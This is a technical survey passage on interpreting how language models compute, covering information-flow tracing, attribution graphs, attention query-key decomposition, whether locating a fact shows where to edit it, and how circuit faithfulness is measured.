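In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) traced flows in the same two models when the prompt contained labelled examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". They scored each connection by multiplying its attention weight by how sensitive the model's error was to that weight. The scores suggested that information moves from each example to its label word, such as "Positive", in the early layers, and from the label words to the final position in later layers.

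To test the first half of this hypothesis, the researchers prevented the label words from reading any earlier text. This changed the predictions substantially in the first five layers but made almost no difference in the last five. Doing the same to randomly chosen words also had little effect. On one news item, when the label words were blocked in the first five layers, the model still chose "World" among the labels, but its five most likely next words changed from "World", "Technology" and similar words to items such as "The" and a line break. The evidence for the second half is a correlation. In the later layers, the label word that received more attention from the final position was usually the label the model chose.

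Another experiment comes closer to showing that the label words hold the information the model needs. Wang and colleagues discarded the examples and kept only the internal vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they kept randomly chosen words in place of the labels, accuracy fell to 31.5%, though the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3%.

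They also used four extra examples per class to train a small set of numbers that adjust how much attention each label word gets. This raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Putting the same examples in the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 46.9%, so the extra data alone does not account for the gain. But the researchers did not compare this method with adjusting the attention to other words, so the result is weaker evidence for the special role of labels than the compression experiment.

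### From a diagnosis to a repair

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used flow tracing to find out why models fail at questions that need two facts. Their method, logit flow, scores individual units in the attention blocks and MLPs by how much each raises the log-probability of the answer. It then looks for earlier MLP units that activate the most important attention units, so it also captures some indirect effects. For a question that needs one fact, such as "Mozart's mother is", they identify four stages in Llama 2:

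1. At "Mozart", MLPs add information about the person.
2. At the same position, attention extracts features of the person. These cannot yet favour "Maria" (his mother) over "Leopold" (his father), because the model has not read the word "mother".
3. At "mother" and at the final position, later MLPs process those features together with the relation.
4. At the same two positions, attention and MLPs extract "Maria".

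Llama 2 often fails on questions that chain two relations, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 568 such questions about people, it gave the right answer 52.3% of the time. In 42.4% of cases it named the intermediate person, which here means answering "Maria" instead of "Leopold". Tracing located the failure in the fourth stage. Llama 2 retrieves a person's features mainly in layers 7 to 20 and combines them with a relation mainly in layers 20 to 31. "Maria" reaches the final position from the word "mother" at around layer 28, when few layers remain to look up her husband. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but they make "Maria" even more likely.

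If information about the middle person arrives at too late a layer, sending it back to an earlier layer should help. Back attention does this by running the model twice. After the first pass, an added attention block lets a low layer read the vectors that higher layers produced at every position, and the model then repeats the computation with the block's output included. Yu and colleagues trained only the added block. With the block at layer 6, accuracy on a set of two-fact questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 and from 3.9% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose for all five models on all five test sets, though sometimes only slightly, as when Qwen2.5 went from 81.7% to 83.0% on one set of arithmetic word problems.

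A successful repair is better evidence for a diagnosis than a convincing diagram is, because the repair could have failed. However, these figures compare a model with a trained addition to a model with no extra training. Some of the gain could come from training on the task, and some from using more computation, about 80% more per generated token by the researchers' estimate.

Two other results link the gain more closely to the diagnosis. When Yu and colleagues trained the block separately at each layer of an older Llama model on addition problems, accuracy rose from 67.1% to a peak of 93.2% at layer 6, then declined steadily at higher layers. The diagnosis predicts this decline, since a higher block leaves fewer layers to use the information, but it does not predict the erratic results below layer 6. In the Mozart example, the trained block also learned to carry information from layers 27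 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the final position, the connection the model had lacked.

### Does the location show what to change?

Back attention changed where information could go. Many researchers have hoped, more directly, that finding where a model keeps a fact would show which weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with causal tracing, a form of patching. The method adds random noise to the subject's token vectors so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original values in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Layers whose restoration brings the answer back presumably carry the fact.

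The researchers then edited the weights of a single MLP in GPT-J to make the model give a false answer to each of 652 questions, trying several layers in turn. Edits did not work best where causal tracing had found the fact, although they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

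The main editing method's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They conclude only that where information is and where best to intervene are different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong about the first.

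The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where information is stored, fails too. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a claim that 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads encode truthfulness. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while a simple edit to random heads usually did not. But when they searched for the best edit at each location, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched retraining the whole model. A successful edit at the traced location is therefore weak evidence unless the same effort fails elsewhere. This also applies to back attention, though the tests across layers are a partial control.

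Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, offer a partial defence of localisation. They agree that editing components chosen by their effect on the output often works no better than editing the whole model. They argue that such methods tend to pick the components that extract a fact for the answer, so an edit there can leave the fact itself in place. They instead edited the early MLPs that look the fact up. For facts about athletes, they found these MLPs by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the vectors in each layer, then choosing the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

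The researchers edited three more recent models to give the wrong sport for selected athletes. Edits to the lookup MLPs carried over much better to multiple-choice questions than other edits did, and were harder to undo. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered up to 63% of the facts about the other half after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. The advantage of editing the lookup MLPs was much smaller when the edit changed every athlete in a sport at once.

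This suggests that a location is more useful when researchers know what the component there does. Guo and colleagues identified the lookup stage by examining what each layer added to the subject's vector, as well as how much the layer affected the output. None of this contradicts Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer to one prompt.

Correctly locating a fact in a model may not show where to edit it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers planted facts either in a model's original weights or in a small set of added weights, so they knew where each fact was. Their method for locating the facts was right in 17 of 18 paired comparisons. They then tried to remove 36 facts. Changing the added weights worked better than changing the original weights for 35 of them, wherever the fact was stored. The storage site was the better place to intervene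 for only 17 of the 36. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies failures of AI agents in five model families, similarly found no measurement that both took little compute and predicted whether editing a traced location would beat ordinary training on corrected examples.

### Which of the four questions have answers?

These studies identify well which inputs mattered and which routes their information took, at least for short prompts and mostly in small or older models. The evidence is strongest where researchers blocked a route or discarded everything outside it, as they did in the work on subjects of factual sentences and on label words.

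Traced flows explain much less about why information took one route and not another. For the "Mary" prompt, the reason is that some heads steer the name movers away from "John", but researchers learned this by patching and by studying what each head does. Information Flow Routes later found many of the same heads without showing that they steer the name movers. Wang and colleagues show that attention to a label word correlates with choosing that label, but not what makes the model attend to one label word over another.

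For factual recall, we partly know what the model computed from the information. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to its vector, and later attention heads extract one of those facts. Researchers learned this by decoding the vectors and switching off components, using the trace to decide where to look. These findings describe what each stage produces, but not how an MLP gets from "Beats Music" to the facts it adds.

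## What can a correct flow graph leave out?

Two hypothetical small Transformers each read two digits and output one. Given the prompt "3 5 =", both use one attention head to copy the 3 to the last position and another to copy the 5. An MLP there then turns the two numbers into an answer. The first model adds them and outputs 8, while the second picks the larger number and outputs 5. A real Transformer could learn either task.

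The two flow graphs can match even in their edge weights. Suppose the heads in both models leave the vector (3, 5) at the last position, followed by a zero for each digit the model might output. Each model's MLP then adds 10 to the entry for its answer. Under the closeness rule of Information Flow Routes, the sum has a length of 18 in both models. The MLP's vector is 8 away from the sum, so its proximity is 18 − 8 = 10. The vector that was already there is 10 away, so its proximity is 18 − 10 = 8. Both graphs therefore assign the two vectors importances of 10/18 and 8/18. The earlier edges also match because the heads do the same thing in both models.

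Both graphs are correct, since everything they record happened. But they leave out what the MLP did with the numbers, which is the only difference between the models, and why the heads read from those two positions. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain both and have made more progress on the MLPs.

### Features as nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, the method behind Anthropic's account of 36+59. Their nodes are features, whereas Information Flow Routes treats each MLP as one piece. To find the features, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP in the model. Training penalised it for errors and for using many features at once, so only around a hundred are active at each token position. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the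 reproduced output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which the researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them.

Labelled features could distinguish the two constructed models. A graph of the adding model might lead from the digits to a feature for "3 + 5" and then to a feature for "say 8". Ameisen and colleagues found features of this kind. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

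The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers replaced all the MLPs with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.) To study one prompt, they therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, so that the final output matches the original model's exactly. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and can't be interpreted. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

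The edges are linear. For a path from source feature s at position j, through one attention head, to target feature t at position i, the edge is:

f(s) · a(i, j) · (e(t) · W d(s))

Here f(s) is how active the source feature is, d(s) is the vector it writes, and e(t) is the vector the target feature responds to. As before, a(i, j) is the attention weight and W is the matrix that determines what the head copies. If the source activation is 4, the attention weight is 0.5 and the last factor is 1.5, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. The full edge between two features is the sum of all such paths, including those through several heads. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each influence counts exactly once. The researchers then prune the graph, and typically keep a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

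One prompt in the paper gives the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and "N". The model continues with "DAG". In the graph, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for outputting each word's first letter in the right position, and meet at "DAG". The graph therefore shows how the three words led to the output, which is much more informative than showing only that they mattered.

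The sums work only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention pattern, treating the recorded weights as constants, as Ferrando and Voita do. If the weights could vary, a stronger source feature might change where the head reads as well as what it carries, and the edges would no longer add up. Freezing the pattern also means that the graphs omit any influence on where a head reads. The researchers suspect this is why "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Their graphs show what information moved, they write, "but not why the model moved that information." The omission is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

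### "Sally" because of "Sally"

For some prompts, an explanation mainly needs to show why the head attends where it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to the output, so the explanation it provides is that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the original graphs, say plainly in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this is not a useful explanation.

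The attribution graph is even a step backwards in this respect, because researchers had already explained induction heads in tiny models. Here, such a head would attend to "Sally" because it follows the first "Aunt", but the graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues report that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. The prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes Haiku's answer, "B", to features on the "B" in the list, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from the same team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues observe that the model has to choose which answer to attend to, and that all the interesting logic is in this choice.

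### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' remedy starts from the score that a head gives each position before the softmax. The score is the product of a query vector and a key vector, both of which are linear functions of the residual stream. We can therefore combine the query and key matrices into a single matrix M and write:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ M x(j)

The next step is to write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders for this, networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. If gₘ is the vector for feature m, and pₘ and rₘ are its activations at the query and key positions, then:

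x(i) = Σₘ pₘ gₘ

x(j) = Σₙ rₙ gₙ

Substituting these into the score and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ pₘ rₙ (gₘᵀ M gₙ)

The full version adds terms for a constant and for the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which make the sum exact.

Suppose the query position has features A and B with activations 2 and 1, and the key position has features C and D with activations 3 and 1. Let gₘᵀ M gₙ be 0.5 for A and C, 0 for A and D, 0.1 for B and C, and −1 for B and D. The four terms are then 3, 0, 0.3 and −1, and the score is 2.3. The pair A and C contributes the most to the score, while the pair B and D lowers it.

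To learn which heads to examine, the researchers also split each edge of the graph into the contributions of individual heads, which they call head loadings. This is hard when two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore place features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

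### What the pairs revealed

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the analysis found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match "first name" features with features for a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the word before. They copy information about "Aunt" onto "Sally", which then carries a feature meaning roughly "name of an aunt or uncle". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they read from "Sally".

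To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads use them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The intervention didn't change the information that the heads would have copied from "Sally", so the change in output must have come from where the heads attended.

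One edge in a flow graph can exist for several reasons. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features at the end of the prompt match "token after 'Mary'" features on the earlier "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other across the same two positions. The cross terms between the two matches are weak, so each contributes to the attention score independently.

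Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph has edges from features for small to features for large, but it doesn't show why one should promote the other. The researchers had guessed that certain heads reverse a word's meaning but could not say what triggered them here. Query-key attribution pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model much less likely to output "grand", and it began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

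For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature on B and injected it into A or C, and report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support this mechanism. But we still know little about how the model decided that B was correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to come from features for 1945 and features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide how these combine.

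The closest real counterpart to the constructed example is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers yes, or no if the prompt has "red" in place of "yellow". In the graph, both answers trace back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different sets of heads carry them. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attends strongly when the colour fits the fruit, and another, the discordance heads, attends when it does not. A graph that adds up all the heads between two positions would hide this difference. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the heads' queries, the answer to the yellow question flipped from yes to no.

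The same heads seem to check whether 18+5=23. The model appears to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart and to compare that difference with the 5 in the prompt. The researchers had expected it to compute the sum and compare it with the stated answer, but found no clear evidence of that. As with 36+59, heavy edges from the numbers would fit either procedure.

### What the pairs still leave out

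These results come from single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. It explains attention scores, but a head uses attention weights, and the softmax makes each position's weight depend on every other position's score. In the invented example, the score of 2.3 would give a weight of 0.91 if the only other position scored 0, but 0.06 if it scored 5. To explain why a head read from one position, researchers may have to explain why it did not read from others. The method can decompose all those scores, including the negative terms, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand.

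Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" simply by giving A higher scores than B. They have so far studied one connection at a time, so any logic that depends on competition between keys "would be invisible to us".

The Aunt Sally analysis also ignores order, which would matter if a story mentioned several aunts and the model had to pick the right one, perhaps the latest. Many models also adjust M according to the distance between two tokens, so part of the score comes from positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

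To stop the model from outputting "Sally", the researchers had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, which they suspect is due to self-repair by heads in later layers. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not altering, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to get the same effect. An explanation that names a few heads may therefore be right about the normal run but fail to predict what happens when those heads stop working.

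Explaining heads one at a time may also be a mistake. Jermyn and colleagues trained a set of features to replace an attention layer, and let each feature draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that some attention behaviours are spread across heads. According to Luger and colleagues, the same team still had no confirmed example of this from a real language model a year later.

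A head's role on one prompt can be narrower than its role in general. The head from the multiple-choice example attends to correct answers on that prompt, but this would be misleading as a general description. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activate the head, and none of the top ones were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including in sentiment classification and dialogue.

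### Other methods for finding what causes attention

Query-key attribution depends on a dictionary of learned features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, work with the head's own matrix instead. In a poster on the method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they ask for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest part of the vector space, such that the head would not have attended to a position if those components had not written there. To narrow the search, they use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, that splits M into pairs of directions:

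M = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The score is then the sum of σₖ (x(i) · uₖ)(vₖ · x(j)) over all pairs (uₖ, vₖ). Each pair acts as a channel, and the head responds when earlier components have written along uₖ at the query position and along vₖ at the key position. Usually a few channels account for most of the effect.

The original version replaces the softmax with a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. This difference is linear, which makes attribution easy, but it can mislead. If a position scores 2.3, the difference is 2.3 whether the two other positions score 0 and 0 or 5 and −5, but the softmax weight is 0.83 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

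*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, ACC++, which uses the real softmax. Its candidate causes are signals, each of which is what one component wrote along one direction. The method estimates how much each signal raised the attention weight, then removes the strongest, recomputes the weight and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. Because it recomputes the weight across all positions, it accounts for competition between them. It needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt. On the name task, its graphs average 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for the earlier version, and 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086.

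ACC++ also partly explains why the head that copies "Mary" does not copy "John". In GPT-2 small, an important name-mover head received different signals depending on which name came first. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that feature. When the correct name comes first, as "Mary" does, this feature doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals of parallel structure. The last edge of the route looks the same in both cases, because the same head reads from the correct name.

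The labels call for some caution because another language model both wrote and judged them, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge matched its label to strongly activating texts more often than to random ones, after a correction for testing many signals. By that fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The traces also don't follow what caused an MLP to write a signal, so they leave out the kind of step that distinguishes adding numbers from taking the larger one.

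In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues start from a feature they already suspect and test for it. They collect query vectors q together with key vectors k that match on the feature and others that don't, and subtract the averages:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

If everything else is the same on average, ΔC contains only the part of the query-key interaction that depends on the feature. The number of directions needed to describe ΔC shows how many dimensions the head uses for that feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, and each category, such as fruits or animals, needed only one direction. Swapping two items' coordinates within the space of five categories moved much of a head's attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping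 random coordinates did. Some attention did not move, so the heads must use other features too.

Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask, for example, where the jam is. Some heads find the box partly by order (the jam came second, so look for the second box) and partly by the identity of the object. Order took up two or three directions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the researchers could divide it into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. Reporting the remainder is useful because most explanations of attention don't show how much they miss. The method's main weakness is that people must choose the features in advance, and the model may use different ones.

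A more drastic approach is to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-2 to close as many attention connections as possible while holding its prediction error almost constant. After training, 0.22% of the connections stayed open. In the retrained model's attribution graphs, an average edge involved 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original's. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

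With so few heads left, the researchers could check what drove each one. "Opposite" and "large" features shaped the keys, while features for bracketed text mainly shaped the queries. They say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis, though in the French prompt the larger effect came from "opposite" features on the query side. Such results explain the retrained model, but the original may reach the same answer in a different way. Draye and colleagues advise against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

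### Is this still flow tracing?

A defender of flow tracing can reply that all these additions also trace information flow. A feature at "Sally" that raises an attention score is also information that reached a head, but through the key rather than the value, the part of the vector that the head copies. Franco and colleagues describe one of their traces as pinpointing "the precise information flow" between components.

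*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) makes this case by noting that Information Flow Routes follows only the value pathway and extending the backward trace through queries, keys and individual MLP units. The extended method still needs only one run of the model and no interventions. In GPT-2 small, on 100 prompts like the "Mary" one, the correct name received the most credit 97% of the time when the trace followed all three pathways, compared with 21% when it followed keys alone. None of the six versions tested follows values alone, so these figures do not show how much queries and keys add to Information Flow Routes.

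A result from Chen and colleagues bears more directly on the dispute. They traced support for the wrong name, "John", in the familiar prompt. The first "John" supplied 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second "John"'s position supplied 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. The trace therefore captures how repetition cancels the second "John"'s support for "John". It also recovered the known link through which certain heads steer the name movers' queries, but such links stand out only when researchers specify which pathway to examine. Chen and colleagues tested only this task, and they note that their method describes what the model did on a given input, not what it would do if something changed.

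An example in *HeadVis* also favours the defenders, because following information one step further back explained a puzzling edge. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". These tokens have no obvious connection, but Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had read from the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a". They also found that the later head responds to a country that doesn't fit with another. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

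The disagreement is therefore partly about what "flow" means. In the narrow sense, it is only what heads carry once their attention patterns are fixed, which leaves out why heads attend where they do. The broader sense covers any influence of one internal value on another. Query-key attribution then traces flow too, and Ameisen and colleagues' graphs were incomplete because they held some of the flow constant. The broader sense seems reasonable and fits how the newer methods work.

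But the constructed example involves more than a choice of words. Suppose the second model finds the larger of two numbers a and b by computing b + max(0, a − b). With 3 and 5, the second term is zero, so a finer trace through the MLP would give all the credit to the 5. The adding model's trace would credit both numbers, so we could tell the two models apart. However, the trace of a third model that always copies the second number would also give all the credit to the 5. To distinguish it from the second model, we would have to try "5 3 =" as well. A trace of one run, however detailed, records only what contributed to one answer, so it can't show which rule the model follows for every input.

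Comparing traces can recover part of a rule. Draye and colleagues trained a small sparse-attention model to add two-digit numbers, and it attends to the carried digit only in sums that require a carry. But a few examples can suggest the wrong rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the pairs of features suggested that the head linked them for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they ran the same prompt with each of those years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

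## Which tests show that an explanation is faithful?

Comparing traces from several prompts can suggest how a model does a task, but this still needs testing. Researchers usually start by picking out a circuit, a small part of the network that they think produces the behaviour. If they have the right circuit, the behaviour should stop when they remove the circuit and continue when they remove everything else.

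### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a task if performance falls without it, and sufficient if performance survives with nothing else. Removing a part, which researchers call ablation, means replacing its output with something less informative. The replacement can be zero, the part's average output over many prompts, or its output on a contrasting prompt, as in activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four tests, depending on the prompt and on whether researchers change the circuit or the rest of the model:

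| The model runs on | Researchers | If the circuit is right | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | Ablate the circuit | The model fails | Necessity |
| The original prompt | Ablate everything else | The model still succeeds | Sufficiency |
| The contrasting prompt | Restore the circuit's original values | The model succeeds | Sufficiency |
| The contrasting prompt | Restore everything else | The model still fails | Necessity |

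Ablating everything outside the circuit tests sufficiency more strictly than restoring the circuit's values. Restored values can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit, whereas ablating those connections leaves the circuit as the only path to the output.

A component can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. If two heads both copy "Mary" to the final position and either would do, each is sufficient for that step but neither is necessary. In a chain of components, every link is necessary but none is sufficient alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the concept of animacy in four models. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large, but ablating only the 20 top-ranked connections eliminated nearly all of it.

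Papers use "faithful" in different senses. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), circuit researchers call a circuit "faithful" if ablating everything outside it preserves performance. This property is sufficiency, which is much narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A circuit can pass this test even if nobody knows what its parts do.

### The faithfulness score

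To measure sufficiency, researchers usually compare the circuit with the whole model and with a baseline in which nothing is intact:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component's value taken from a contrasting prompt.

Suppose the whole model rates "Mary" 3 higher than "John" on the familiar prompt and 3 lower on the contrasting prompt. If it still rates "Mary" 1.8 higher on the familiar prompt with only the circuit intact, the score is (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

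The score can fall below 0 or above 1. If the circuit leaves out components that normally favour "John", the preference for "Mary" might rise to 4.2, for a score of 1.2. If the circuit pushes the preference down to −3.6, the score is −0.1. A score above 1 also means that the circuit does not match the full model, though it is easy to mistake for a better result.

The leading methods on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues score well above 1, which is about what circuits that matched the model at every size would get. This version of the benchmark's score averages f over circuits of many sizes, and higher values count as better. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 for its method, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains its ranking of components to keep the right answer's lead as large as possible. Its score suggests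 that it is very good at finding components that promote the answer, but the resulting circuits exaggerate the model's preference rather than reproduce it.

Arora and colleagues also point out that scores far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset scores below 1 at others. They add an accuracy-based measure of how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one. This measure cannot exceed 1, but it misses any change too small to alter which answer ranks higher.

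Scores can also cancel out between prompts. A circuit that scores 170% on one prompt and 30% on another has a perfect average of 100%. Miller and colleagues found this in the best-known circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses for the name task. It matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's original score was 87%, but this depended on how its discoverers ran the test. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, while using values from other prompts instead of averages tended to lower it. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with individual connections at specified positions, had a median score well above 100%.

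Some of this variation comes from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny Transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries no useful information except each token's position. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. If the replacement value comes from another prompt instead, the positions stay the same and the circuit can leave the connection out. A score therefore means little unless the researchers also state what they used to replace the parts outside the circuit.

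Researchers also need to test the exact circuit they report. Many studies identify particular connections but, when testing the circuit, keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this more lenient test can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could pass these tests and still reveal little about a task, because the model might need it for every task or because it might be an average of circuits that differ between examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of its parts recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

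The experiments covered six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, questions about an object's colour, and easier and harder science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B. The parts were scored with two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages gradients between two prompts, while RelP uses modified gradients that conserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

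For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they compared the circuit with a random set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

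If accuracy is normally 100%, but falls to 90% without the random set and to 40% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. Specificity is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median reuse across examples | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
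| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and circuits of MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern. The gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was then 1.6 points for heads, 6.9 for MLP blocks and over 30 for neurons.

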